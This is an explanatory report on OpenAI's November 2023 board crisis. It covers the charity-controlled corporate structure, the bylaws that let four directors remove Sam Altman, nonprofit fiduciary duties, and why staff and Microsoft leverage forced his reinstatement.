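# Philip Hackney on OpenAI's November 2023 Board Crisis and Nonprofit Governance

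## Philip Hackney, OpenAI's structure and the five days in November 2023

Philip Hackney is a law professor at the University of Pittsburgh who studies nonprofit organisations and the tax rules that apply to them. A former lawyer for the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), he regularly explains nonprofit law to the press. That area of law became central to a public dispute in November 2023, when OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November and agreed by the following Tuesday to take him back. The directors who dismissed him sat on the board of a charity, and the business he ran, which had taken billions of dollars from Microsoft, was a subsidiary of that charity.

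Searches for Hackney's name and OpenAI's found no comment by him on the episode, from those weeks or later. He often talks to reporters, so one may well exist, perhaps in a broadcaster's archive or on a law professors' blog that the searches did not cover. His opinion of the board's decision is unknown, so the analysis of it has to come from other lawyers and scholars.

Nonprofit law gave OpenAI's board its authority over the business and fixed the purpose the directors had to serve. It provided much less guidance on how a board can uphold a decision that the staff and the main investor oppose.

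### Hackney's career and research

Hackney ran a used and rare bookshop in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, for seven years before taking a law degree at Louisiana State University, as he recounts in Pitt Law's *Faculty Spotlight*. He then clerked for a federal appeals judge and in 2002 joined the Houston firm Baker Botts. According to Pitt Law's *Philip Hackney*, his work there covered mergers, securities offerings and investigations into accounting irregularities. He left corporate practice for a master's degree in tax law at New York University, where he found his specialty in tax-exempt organisations, whose purpose exempts them from federal income tax.

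He worked in the exempt organizations group of the IRS's Office of the Chief Counsel from 2006 to 2011. According to *Philip Hackney*, a biography from EACUBO, an association of university business officers, he oversaw the drafting of regulations, wrote briefs for the IRS in the US Tax Court, advised the Justice Department on its briefs in the federal district and appeals courts, and advised the IRS commissioner on exemption law. He then taught at Louisiana State for seven years before moving to Pittsburgh.

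Some of Hackney's less prominent work also relates to the OpenAI case. In 2014 he served on the committee that updated the governance principles of Independent Sector, a coalition of American nonprofits. He also co-wrote a treatise on limited liability companies in Louisiana. OpenAI's operating business in 2023 was a limited liability company, though not a Louisiana one.

His main research is on how tax exemption affects democracy. In a 2017 article on labour unions, he argued that the exemption, as Congress designed it, tends to weaken labour's political voice. In *Political Justice and Tax Policy*, Hackney (2020) considered social welfare organisations, which are tax-exempt and have more freedom to engage in politics than charities do. He argued that tax policy should be judged by democratic values as well as by the usual tests of fairness and efficiency. He has gone further on private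 foundations, which are charities typically funded by one family or company. Capital Research Center's *A “Perversely Bold” Idea* (2020) discusses his suggestion that they should lose their tax exemption altogether. None of these works is about a charity that controls a technology company, so it would be a stretch to infer his view of OpenAI from them.

Hackney says reporters call him because "tax-exempt organizations are sexy from a news perspective". He told Pitt Law that scholarship has little effect if academics cannot explain it to people on the street.

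### How control ran in 2023

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In a statement quoted in Understanding AI's *There may only be two people who can stop OpenAI's for-profit pivot*, they announced that it would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its legal entity was OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware nonprofit corporation. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) describes it as a 501(c)(3) organisation, a reference to the section of the tax code that covers charities.

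A charity has no owners. It can earn a surplus but cannot pay it out as dividends. Its directors answer to its charitable mission, the public benefit it is legally bound to pursue, rather than to shareholders as a company's directors would. OpenAI's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better, benefits all of humanity.

Directors of any corporation owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to serve someone else's interests or a set purpose rather than their own interests. The law firm Rimon (2026) lists duties of care, loyalty and obedience for nonprofit directors. The duty of obedience is specific to nonprofits and binds directors to the charity's stated purpose. Because nonprofits have no shareholders who can sue the directors, enforcement falls mostly to the state attorney general, the state's chief law officer,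 who supervises charities and can go to court to protect their assets and purposes. Axios' *OpenAI governance opens it to state AG pressure* (2025) describes state attorneys general as the primary regulators of US nonprofits. The IRS, Hackney's former employer, determines whether an organisation still qualifies for its tax exemption.

Because a charity has no owners, it cannot raise money by selling shares. By the late 2010s OpenAI needed far more computing power than it could expect donors to pay for, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. OpenAI called the subsidiary a "capped-profit" company because investors could earn only up to a fixed multiple of what they put in.

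Between the charity and the business stood a chain of companies. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* sets it out as of September 2025, and OpenAI's own website showed essentially the same diagram in 2023:

- At the top, the board of directors governed OpenAI, Inc., the charity.
- The charity wholly owned and controlled a company called OpenAI GP LLC, whose job was to manage the for-profit side.
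- Under that manager, a holding company pooled the economic interests of the charity, the employees and the investors.
- The holding company was the majority owner of OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit subsidiary that ran the business. Microsoft held a minority economic interest in it.

Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, describe a similar arrangement in March 2024, with a for-profit partnership that had its own for-profit subsidiary. The "GP" in the managing company's name stands for general partner. The general partner makes the decisions in such a partnership, while the limited partners supply money and receive a share of the returns. Investors could therefore put money in at the lower levels without gaining any votes at the top. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2023) called the charity the "controlling shareholder", which is right about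 who had control but makes the arrangement sound more ordinary than it was. The charity had control because it owned the manager, and it did not need to hold most of the economic value.

Microsoft, the investor with the most at stake, had committed about $13 billion by November 2023 but had no board seat (Confino, 2023, *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission from*, Fortune). The subsidiary's operating agreement, the contract that sets out how a limited liability company runs, also put the charity's mission ahead of investors' returns. Not For Private Gain, an open letter against OpenAI's later restructuring, treats that clause as one of the main safeguards the public had.

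The profit cap is easiest to follow with numbers. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* gives Microsoft's limit as 100 times its initial investment. If an investor puts in an amount *I*, and the profits due on that stake before any cap come to *R*, then the investor receives the smaller of *R* and 100 × *I*. Anything above that goes to the nonprofit. A $10 million stake can thus return at most $1 billion:

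| Profits due on a $10 million stake, before the cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives from the excess |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

On the same terms, Microsoft's first $1 billion could return up to $100 billion. OpenAI said in 2019 that it expected lower caps for later rounds, so it would be wrong to apply that multiple to Microsoft's whole $13 billion.

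The table also shows that the cap had little effect in an ordinary year. An investor who made 40 times their money, already an extraordinary return, would lose nothing to it, and OpenAI in 2023 was nowhere near profits on that scale. The cap determined who would get the money if the company one day became immensely valuable, and did not affect who could dismiss the chief executive.

That power belonged to the charity's board. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI after CEO Sam Altman's bombshell firing* (2023) quotes a New York Times report that the board could govern the capped-profit company's activities, "including firing the chief executive". This is formal control, the power that law and governing documents confer. Practical control, which an organisation chart does not show, is the ability to make a decision hold when staff, funders and suppliers resist it.

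At most large technology companies, founders are harder to remove. The founders of Meta and Google hold a special class of shares with extra votes, so outside investors cannot easily oust them, according to the AP report in Newsday. Altman had no such protection. By his own account he owned no direct stake in OpenAI, and shares in the subsidiary would not have given him votes in the charity anyway. Other AI developers have also adopted unusual corporate structures, and the law professors Fan and Nguyen trace those of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in part to worries about AI safety. They doubt that company boards will attend to safety unprompted and propose that the law require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee.

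The board had also shrunk. Three directors left during 2023: Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn; Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman; and Shivon Zilis, an executive at the brain-implant company Neuralink. Of the six who remained, two ran the company, Altman as chief executive and Greg Brockman as president and chairman of the board. The others were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Four votes were now a majority, which they would not have been on a board of nine.

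### From the dismissal to the new board

On **Friday 17 November**, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner removed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered it in exercising its responsibilities, and that it had lost confidence in his ability to lead. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned as president a few hours later. According to Confino, Microsoft had about a minute's warning.

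On Saturday 18 November, Axios obtained an internal memo that attributed Altman's firing to a "breakdown in communications" between him and the board, and ruled out "malfeasance". The Verge and The Wall Street Journal were already reporting that Altman was discussing a return.

On **Sunday 19 November**, the talks failed for the moment. The board replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch.

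On Monday 20 November, Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman and offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, most of whom had signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever, one of the four who had voted to dismiss Altman, wrote publicly that he regretted his part in it and would try to reunite the company.

On **Tuesday 21 November**, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return, with a new board made up of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce; Larry Summers, an economist and former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Altman never took up the Microsoft job. A week later, MacLellan (2023) wrote about the new board's shortcomings in Fortune, in *3 problems with the new OpenAI board and what the company needs*.

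**Wednesday 29 November.** OpenAI confirmed that Altman was chief executive again and that the three-member board was in place.

Of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman, only D'Angelo kept a seat. Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024, after a law firm had finished reviewing the affair, as Gerut (2024) reported in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board as law firm’s review rips*. The legal structure did not change during the crisis. The charity still controlled the business at the end of November, though its board had changed. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit.

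### What the board meant by "candid"

The board's announcement gave no example of Altman's alleged lack of candour, and the directors declined to give one in the following days. Other explanations soon appeared. Axios, drawing partly on Bloomberg's reporting, traced the conflict to disagreements over how fast Altman was turning the research into products. Many people have since remembered the episode as a conflict between caution and commercial interests.

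Later evidence is more consistent with what the board originally said. The summary OpenAI released of the law firm's review attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between the board and Altman. In May 2026, Toner testified in a lawsuit against OpenAI brought by Elon Musk, one of its co-founders. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media and described this as part of a wider pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).

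Both sources had a stake in the story. The new board, which owed its existence to Altman's return, commissioned the review, and Toner was defending a decision that led to her losing her board seat. But their interests were opposed, and both attributed the trouble to the relationship between the board and its chief executive. That explanation is compatible with a real dispute over commercialisation, because a director who is worried about the pace of product releases has more need to hear about them beforehand. The directors of a charity that owns a business they do not run depend on its chief executive for most of what they know about it.

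## What the nonprofit board had the power and the duty to do

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors removed Altman and Brockman from the board and fired Altman as chief executive. These were separate decisions, and the charity's bylaws set a different procedure for each. Those procedures explain how four of the six directors could act against the other two without warning.

### Four votes out of six

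Charities that hold assets in California must register with the state's attorney general, so OpenAI's bylaws are public. They are attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), along with the certificate of incorporation, the founding document that the charity filed in Delaware in 2015.

A Delaware nonprofit can have members, who elect the directors much as shareholders elect a company's board. At OpenAI, the members were whoever sat on the board, so the same six people could act either as members or as the board.

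As members, the directors could act by written consent, a signed document that replaces a vote at a meeting. The bylaws required no prior notice, and the document needed only as many signatures as a motion would need votes with everyone present, which was four of the six members. Only members could elect directors, and they could remove one "with or without cause".

The board's own rules were stricter. Directors could act in writing only if all of them signed. Otherwise they had to meet, and although any two directors could call a meeting, every director was entitled to 48 hours' notice by phone or email. As long as Altman and Brockman remained directors, the other four could not dismiss Altman in writing, and a properly called meeting would have given both men two days' warning. The way round this was to remove them as directors first:

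| Step | Acting as | Votes needed | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove Altman and Brockman as directors | Members | 4 of 6 | None |
| Dismiss Altman as chief executive | Board | All 4 remaining, in writing | None |
| Elect new directors | Members | 3 of 4 | None |

This sequence is a reconstruction from the bylaws, and the four may have proceeded differently. The margin was narrow. If Sutskever had declined to sign on the Friday, the members would have split three to three, and Altman and Brockman would have stayed on the board. By the Monday, when he publicly regretted his part, only four members were left, and the other three were a majority without him.

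The members must have amended the 2017 text at least once by 2023, because it limits the board to seven directors and OpenAI began that year with nine. The central rule seems to have survived, since Godoy (2023), in *Few ways to force OpenAI governance changes*, reported for Reuters during the crisis that only directors could elect or remove directors.

OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation states that the corporation "shall not have any members". This contradicts the bylaws, and in Delaware the certificate prevails. OpenAI later reworded the certificate and may have fixed the problem. Even if it had not, a challenge on that ground would have been difficult. In a 2014 case about the Sudan Relief Fund, summarised in Potter Anderson's *Bishop Gassis v. Corkery*, a Delaware court upheld a charity board's removal of a fellow director. It held that even if three of the eight directors had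 no valid claim to their seats, that alone did not invalidate the board's actions.

### Investors without votes

The board controlled the business through the charity's managing company, OpenAI GP LLC, and nobody at the lower levels had to approve its decisions. Fortune (2023), which had seen a map of the structure, reported that the nonprofit held full governance rights over the holding company.

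Investors had accepted in writing that the mission ranked above profit. The subsidiary's operating agreement, as Aprill and colleagues quote it, advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation" and added that it would be hard to know what role money would play once artificial general intelligence existed. The April 2023 agreement for one of the investors' companies, OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), also ranked the mission above profit. It warned more bluntly, on its first page, that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to. The company could put all of its cash flow into research.

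OpenAI's investors could not vote out directors whose decisions they disliked, as shareholders in an ordinary company can. Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told Confino that it was unusual for people who supply so much capital to have no voice in how a business uses it.

Alexander Reid, a lawyer at BakerHostetler who advises nonprofits, told Godoy that only judges or state attorneys general could force the board to step down or change. He said it is very common for nonprofit boards to elect their own successors. Directors can, however, sue fellow directors for failing in their duties. After the dismissals, Sutskever was perhaps the only person outside government who could formally contest the decision. Reid said that such suits usually concern suspected misconduct over spending or pay. People who disagree about a nonprofit's direction more often leave and start another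 one.

### The directors' three duties

The directors answered to no voters, so their main legal constraint was their fiduciary duty. They owed the charity care and loyalty, as well as obedience to its purpose. Care requires directors to make a reasonable effort to learn the important facts before they decide. Loyalty requires them to put the charity's interests ahead of their own.

Directors of an ordinary company also owe duties of care and loyalty, but Delaware law requires them to seek the greatest long-term value for stockholders, as Greco and Guarnera (2026) explain in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*. They may consider employees, customers or the public only as a means to that end. A charity's directors must instead serve its charitable purpose, and money is one means of doing so.

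The main Delaware authority on this is the state Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), which the Delaware Court of Chancery (2026) still cited in April 2026. Fred Kirby, the sole remaining member of a foundation that his grandfather had endowed with a five-and-dime store fortune, secretly made his wife and four children members in 1984. Two years later his three siblings, who were directors, tried to change the bylaws so that the directors would be the members. Kirby and his family then removed them from the board. The siblings sued, and Delaware's attorney general joined them.

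The court upheld the removals because Kirby owed duties to the foundation but not to his fellow directors. As long as he posed no threat to the foundation, he could remove them "for any reason or even for no reason at all". On that reasoning, excluding Brockman from the 2023 deliberations did not legally wrong him as a director, and it could matter only if it harmed the charity.

The judges also said that because a charity exists for a limited purpose, those who run it have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". Courts will not second-guess the wisdom of a decision that is valid on its face, but an action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the goals, or that jeopardises the assets, is beyond the corporation's powers. Advancing the goals and protecting the assets usually go together, but they did not at OpenAI in November 2023, because the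 charity's major asset was a business whose chief executive the directors no longer trusted.

### Dismissing a successful chief executive

Under the bylaws, the board could remove any officer without giving a reason, subject to any employment contract. Altman's commercial record makes it hard to judge whether the board was right to use that power on him. Lawyers at Foley & Lardner, writing in LegalTech News, credited him with a key role in raising the company's capital. They also noted reported revenue of more than $1.6 billion a year and a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion. In hindsight, they wrote, his quick reinstatement suggested that those benefits should have outweighed the harm the board saw to the mission.

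Altman's reinstatement is a weak basis for an argument about the directors' duty. It showed how much support he had, but not that the directors had misjudged him.

Aprill and colleagues start from the charity's purpose. The directors who removed Altman, most of whom had no financial interest in the business, seemed worried that they could no longer supervise him or tell whether he was advancing that purpose. If so, they were acting responsibly. The bylaws, which fully protect a director who relies in good faith on officers' reports, give this view some support. A director who doubts those reports can hardly rely on them in good faith, so a chief executive's lack of candour is a problem for the board however much revenue the business earns.

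Testimony in Musk's lawsuit in 2026 bears on whether the directors had such doubts. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley said in a video deposition that the board's concerns included resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit board may properly fire a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, and that failing to give the board complete and reliable information is unacceptable. He was Musk's expert witness, paid $1,500 an hour, and was answering questions that assumed Musk's version of the facts. But his general account of a board's role is conventional and does not depend on that version.

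The jury took less than two hours to find for OpenAI, according to Northwestern University's *Northwestern legal expert on jury ruling in OpenAI’s favor* (2026). Musk had alleged that Altman and Brockman broke a founding agreement, so the verdict did not settle whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

### "Consistent with the mission"

OpenAI employees alleged in their open letter that the board had told the company's leaders that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. This sounded reckless to many readers, and it raises the question of whether a board could lawfully hold that view.

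In LegalTech News, the Foley & Lardner lawyers doubted that current law lets directors favour the interests of "all of humanity", which are hard to ascertain, to the exclusion of the subsidiary's investors and employees. They cited *Oberly* to argue that a nonprofit director's duties are "measured under standards developed in the jurisprudence of for-profit corporations". In the judgment, those words describe a point that the Kirby siblings accepted. The court applied corporate law to the foundation, but it also added the special duty to the charity's goals, which the article leaves out.

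Aprill and colleagues disagree. They argue that the directors owed their duties to the nonprofit in light of its charitable purposes, and that those purposes were meant to drive every company beneath it. They have the better argument on the narrow question of whom the board served. Investors had signed agreements that put the mission ahead of profit, and a charity whose directors had to weigh investors' returns equally with its mission would have trouble remaining a charity.

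OpenAI's charter, its published statement of principles, also commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) concludes from this that the mission might require OpenAI not to compete in some circumstances, so the sentence that shocked the staff could be true.

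It is much less clear that this was true that weekend. No such rival was waiting to take over. Microsoft was offering to hire the staff, and Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told Confino that the board had "basically handed their IP to Microsoft on a platter". The same people might have kept building the same technology at a company with no charitable purpose and no charity controlling it. The nonprofit would have lost its influence over the work and most likely its financial claim on the results, which consisted of a reported 2% or so of the equity plus all profits above the investors' cap.

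Whether the board could close the business also depends on how the charity's purpose is worded. The 2015 certificate committed the charity to fund research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public's benefit, which is difficult to do without a laboratory. The later version, which Not For Private Gain quotes, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A board could serve that purpose by closing a dangerous business, but it would need grounds for thinking that the closure made the world safer. A court applying *Oberly* would probably also expect the directors to have considered the assets they were giving up.

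### Taking him back

The reinstatement has attracted less legal analysis than the dismissal, although it is arguably harder to reconcile with the board's stated reasons. If the directors could not trust Altman's reports on Friday, nothing had happened by Tuesday to make those reports more reliable. Schizer's standard, that a board should not tolerate a chief executive who keeps it uninformed, supports the dismissal but would weigh equally against the return.

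The best defence of the board's decision to give way is its duty to protect the charity's assets. By then more than 90% of the employees were threatening to leave. Giving way kept the laboratory inside the charity's structure, and the board attached conditions. The new directors were to expand the board, improve the governance structure and oversee an independent review of what had happened. There is also no sign that the departing directors profited from the deal. They gave up their seats, whereas the Kirby siblings had complained of entrenchment.

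Altman, Microsoft and the staff could demand new directors, but under the bylaws only the sitting directors could elect them. The board that had dismissed Altman therefore had to choose its replacements, and in doing so it owed the charity the same duties as when it dismissed him. A court would very likely have treated the agreement on a new board as a judgment the directors were entitled to make. Whether that judgment was good depended on how independent the new board turned out to be.

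### How careful was the process?

A board can act within its powers and for a proper purpose and still make a decision badly. The announcement of Altman's dismissal referred to a "deliberative review process", which the Foley & Lardner lawyers in LegalTech News read as a claim to have met the duty of care. They were sceptical, citing the surprise termination, Brockman's exclusion, the two interim chief executives in quick succession, the short notice to Microsoft, and the apparent disregard for the pending sale of employees' shares.

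Most of these criticisms concern what the directors knew about the likely consequences more than what they knew about Altman. He was reportedly also talking to investors about AI ventures of his own, including a chipmaker, which gave the board another matter to look into. The board could have built a thorough case for dismissing him and still planned poorly for what followed. Secrecy is easy to defend when a board distrusts its chief executive, but failing to settle on a successor or prepare an explanation the staff might accept is harder to excuse at a research company whose value lay largely in its people.

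The Foley & Lardner lawyers could not tell whether the board had consulted anyone, but noted that Delaware courts look favourably on directors who take competent, independent advice. In 2026, trial witnesses accused the board of following bad legal advice. Experts who spoke to Atkins for *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (2026) thought poor governance was the more likely cause. If the directors did follow a lawyer's advice, even bad advice, that would help them somewhat on the duty of care by showing that they had sought guidance, though it would not make their plan any better.

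### The duty since October 2025

When OpenAI replaced the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation (PBC), the charity's directors kept their obligations. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI requires the directors to further the mission and to act with loyalty and care. The restructuring changed more at the subsidiary, whose earlier agreements had put the mission ahead of profit in every decision.

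By default, directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate. In July 2026, a Delaware court explained how much freedom this gives directors when it dismissed a suit over the rescue of MPower Financing, a PBC short of cash. The rescue let two lenders raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders argued that the directors should have sought the highest price, as an ordinary company's directors must when they sell control. Greco and Guarnera explain that PBC directors have no such obligation, and that the statute protects their balancing if they are informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would approve the result.

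That freedom lets a PBC board give up profit for its public benefit, but it also lets the board give the benefit modest weight, and a court will rarely interfere. The attorneys general of California and Delaware therefore insisted on an exception for OpenAI. On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) specifies that they may not consider stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. On all other issues, they balance the mission with those interests. Not For Private Gain regretted that the exception does not explicitly cover other matters where profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

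The two boards also have nearly the same members. A person who sits on both must serve only the mission as a director of the charity, but may have to weigh stockholders' returns as a director of the PBC. California's agreement requires annual training for these directors on their duties in each role.

The outcome of a dispute like the one in 2023 would now depend partly on how the directors classified it. Musk's lawyers alleged at trial that Altman had released a version of GPT-4 without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. A PBC board that dismissed a chief executive for such conduct would have a strong case for considering the mission alone. If the board instead objected to learning of a product launch from social media, stockholders could argue that this was an ordinary business matter and that their interests counted too. As of September 2026, according to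 Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security".

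## Why the board's legal control did not hold

The directors reversed Altman's dismissal themselves within five days. No court, regulator or shareholder vote had overturned it, and the directors still had every legal power they had used to dismiss him. They gave in because the people and companies that kept OpenAI running were free to leave and were about to do so.

### What the directors could not command

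Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, note that all of the charity's employees moved to the capped-profit subsidiary when OpenAI created it in 2019. The directors therefore had no staff of their own to check what executives told them, answer reporters or run a laboratory. The charity's wealth was mostly its claim on the subsidiary's future profits, which would be worth very little if the researchers left.

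The researchers also had a lot of money at stake. Aprill and colleagues give the reported value of the business as $80 billion to $90 billion, and many employees owned part of it. In February 2024 they were able to sell shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review. Without dilution from new shares, a stake worth $1 million at the earlier valuation would have grown to about $2.8 million. During the crisis, however, outside investors were backing out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering whether to value the company's equity at zero.

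Microsoft had leverage as OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, and much of its investment probably took the form of credits for its own cloud service. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. Microsoft also held a perpetual licence to OpenAI's technology, according to Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain*, written during the crisis. OpenAI had promised to reserve artificial general intelligence licences for the nonprofit and humanity, but that promise covered a future technology and did not help the board with existing models. If the staff moved to Microsoft, they could continue much the same work.

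On the Monday after Altman's firing, by Fried and Reiter's count, 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Microsoft's job offers made the threat believable. They also gave employees with no strong feelings about Altman a reason to sign. Their OpenAI shares would be nearly worthless if most of their colleagues left, even if they stayed themselves, but would keep their value if the letter worked. Sutskever signed, as did Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive three days earlier.

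### Did the money win?

That Monday, Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine wrote that the board had all the governance rights and the investors had none, but that the investors had the money. *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash* (Aspan, 2023) quotes his argument that the directors could keep control of the legal entities forever, but that this would be of little use if everyone had left. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, took the same view in a Fortune commentary in May 2026, writing that capital prevailed over the board's charter when the two conflicted.

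Investor pressure alone did not make the directors give in. Microsoft, Thrive and other investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend, but the directors refused. On Sunday they hired Shear and told employees in a memo that dismissing Altman was the "only path" to defending the mission. They gave in only after the staff letter. Microsoft's money still mattered, because it made it easy for the staff to leave.

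*Amoral Drift* fits that sequence better, because its argument centres on "superstakeholders", people who supply a company with something essential and also own a share of its future profits. The chapter builds on a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about publicly traded companies. In their account, a company with a social mission tends to abandon it because shareholders will sell to a bidder who promises higher profits, and directors pursue profits to keep such bidders away. OpenAI had protected itself against shareholders by denying them votes. But it had also given equity to its engineers and main supplier, who did not need votes because they could cripple the company by leaving.

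The chapter includes some acknowledged speculation about what happened inside OpenAI. The profit motive is hard to separate from everything else the staff felt that weekend. Many of them probably liked working for Altman, and the board had given them almost no reason to think he should go. Aprill and colleagues make the more modest point that the letter "may have meant more" if its signatories had not stood to profit from the valuation.

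If equity was the problem, a company could pay its staff differently. *Amoral Drift* considers giving employees shares only if the company meets safety goals, but argues that whoever measures safety would control everyone's pay, and that a three-year award would do little to discourage employees from taking risks whose harm may take decades to appear. The company could also raise cash for salaries by selling bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, but few investors would buy them.

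### A badly prepared dismissal

The directors also weakened their own position unnecessarily. The new board commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors could therefore choose whether to dismiss him, and presumably when. WilmerHale also found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, completing a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had not expected the decision to destabilise the company.

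The directors did not expect a revolt, which probably explains why they did not prepare for one. They gave the staff no example of Altman's alleged lack of candour, although senior leaders had complained about him. If any of those leaders had been willing to speak publicly, employees could have weighed the complaints against their loyalty to Altman and the value of their shares. The board also seems to have chosen Murati without making sure of her support.

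The board's small size also weakened its position. The vote had depended on Sutskever, and his later reversal was very damaging. Reid Hoffman, an experienced technology investor who had left the board earlier that year, could have told the directors how investors were likely to react. *Amoral Drift* emphasizes structure, but it also allows that the directors may have misjudged the staff and Microsoft because they were so far from daily operations.

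Better preparation might have helped the board. The directors held out against the investors for a weekend, so they were not bound to lose. The staff were the group they had the best chance of persuading, but they barely tried. Choosing a successor whom the researchers respected and giving a few concrete examples of why they dismissed Altman might have kept enough people for the company to carry on. But the share sale would still have been at risk, and Microsoft could still have offered everyone a job. The structure made any dismissal of Altman very damaging, and because the board planned poorly, it suffered all of the damage and achieved nothing.

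### The case that the board had too much power

Fried and Reiter, who study corporate governance at Harvard, consider the episode from the investors' side. They call OpenAI's directors "self-appointed mission guardians", meaning people who choose their own successors, can override investors and answer only to themselves. The usual worry is that such guardians will be too weak, but Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much, harming investors and defeating their own mission.

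The other main example is Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that it would not renew the Israeli licensee's licence. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value in the dispute that followed, and then gave the licensee what he needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, which was the opposite of what the board wanted.

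Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI's directors nearly wiped out the investors, at least partly over safety concerns. Altman then returned, most of the directors left, and some of the more safety-minded researchers, reportedly including Sutskever and Murati, eventually left to found competitors. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors who answered to investors would have caused either crisis. They prefer the arrangement at Anthropic, a rival AI company, where a large enough majority of stockholders can remove the guardians.

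The comparison with Ben & Jerry's is weaker on the mission than on the investors. According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. If the directors wanted a chief executive whose reports they could trust, Altman's return defeated that aim, and the later departure of safety researchers is less direct evidence that they failed. The investors narrowly avoided a disaster, and within three months Thrive was paying a price that valued the company at $80 billion.

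Fried and Reiter also acknowledge that they do not know whether such guardians are good for society, which is fair, since their evidence comes from two companies. Their warning still fits the structural explanation, because OpenAI's board could destroy most of the company's value by itself but needed the staff and Microsoft to preserve any of it.

### Why nobody outside stepped in

The law gave the board its authority but offered little means of defending it, because employees are entitled to resign and Microsoft was entitled to hire them. A state attorney general can stop a charity from giving its assets away but cannot order engineers to stay, so even one who acted within hours would have found little to prohibit.

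Officials could have investigated afterwards. In January 2024 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate whether the charity had come under the control of its own subsidiary and, if so, to seek the charity's dissolution. The charity was not dissolved. In their March 2024 post, Aprill and colleagues doubted that state and federal regulators could intervene effectively with such depleted budgets. The IRS could have withdrawn the charity's tax exemption, but that would not have restored the directors' authority.

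The attorneys general had more influence when OpenAI planned to restructure, because they could object to the plan, which at first would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. The review took just over a year. Bonta's investigation lasted a year and a half, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Under pressure from both offices, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. In November 2023 nobody needed the attorneys general's consent, and a review on that timescale would have started long after the outcome was settled.

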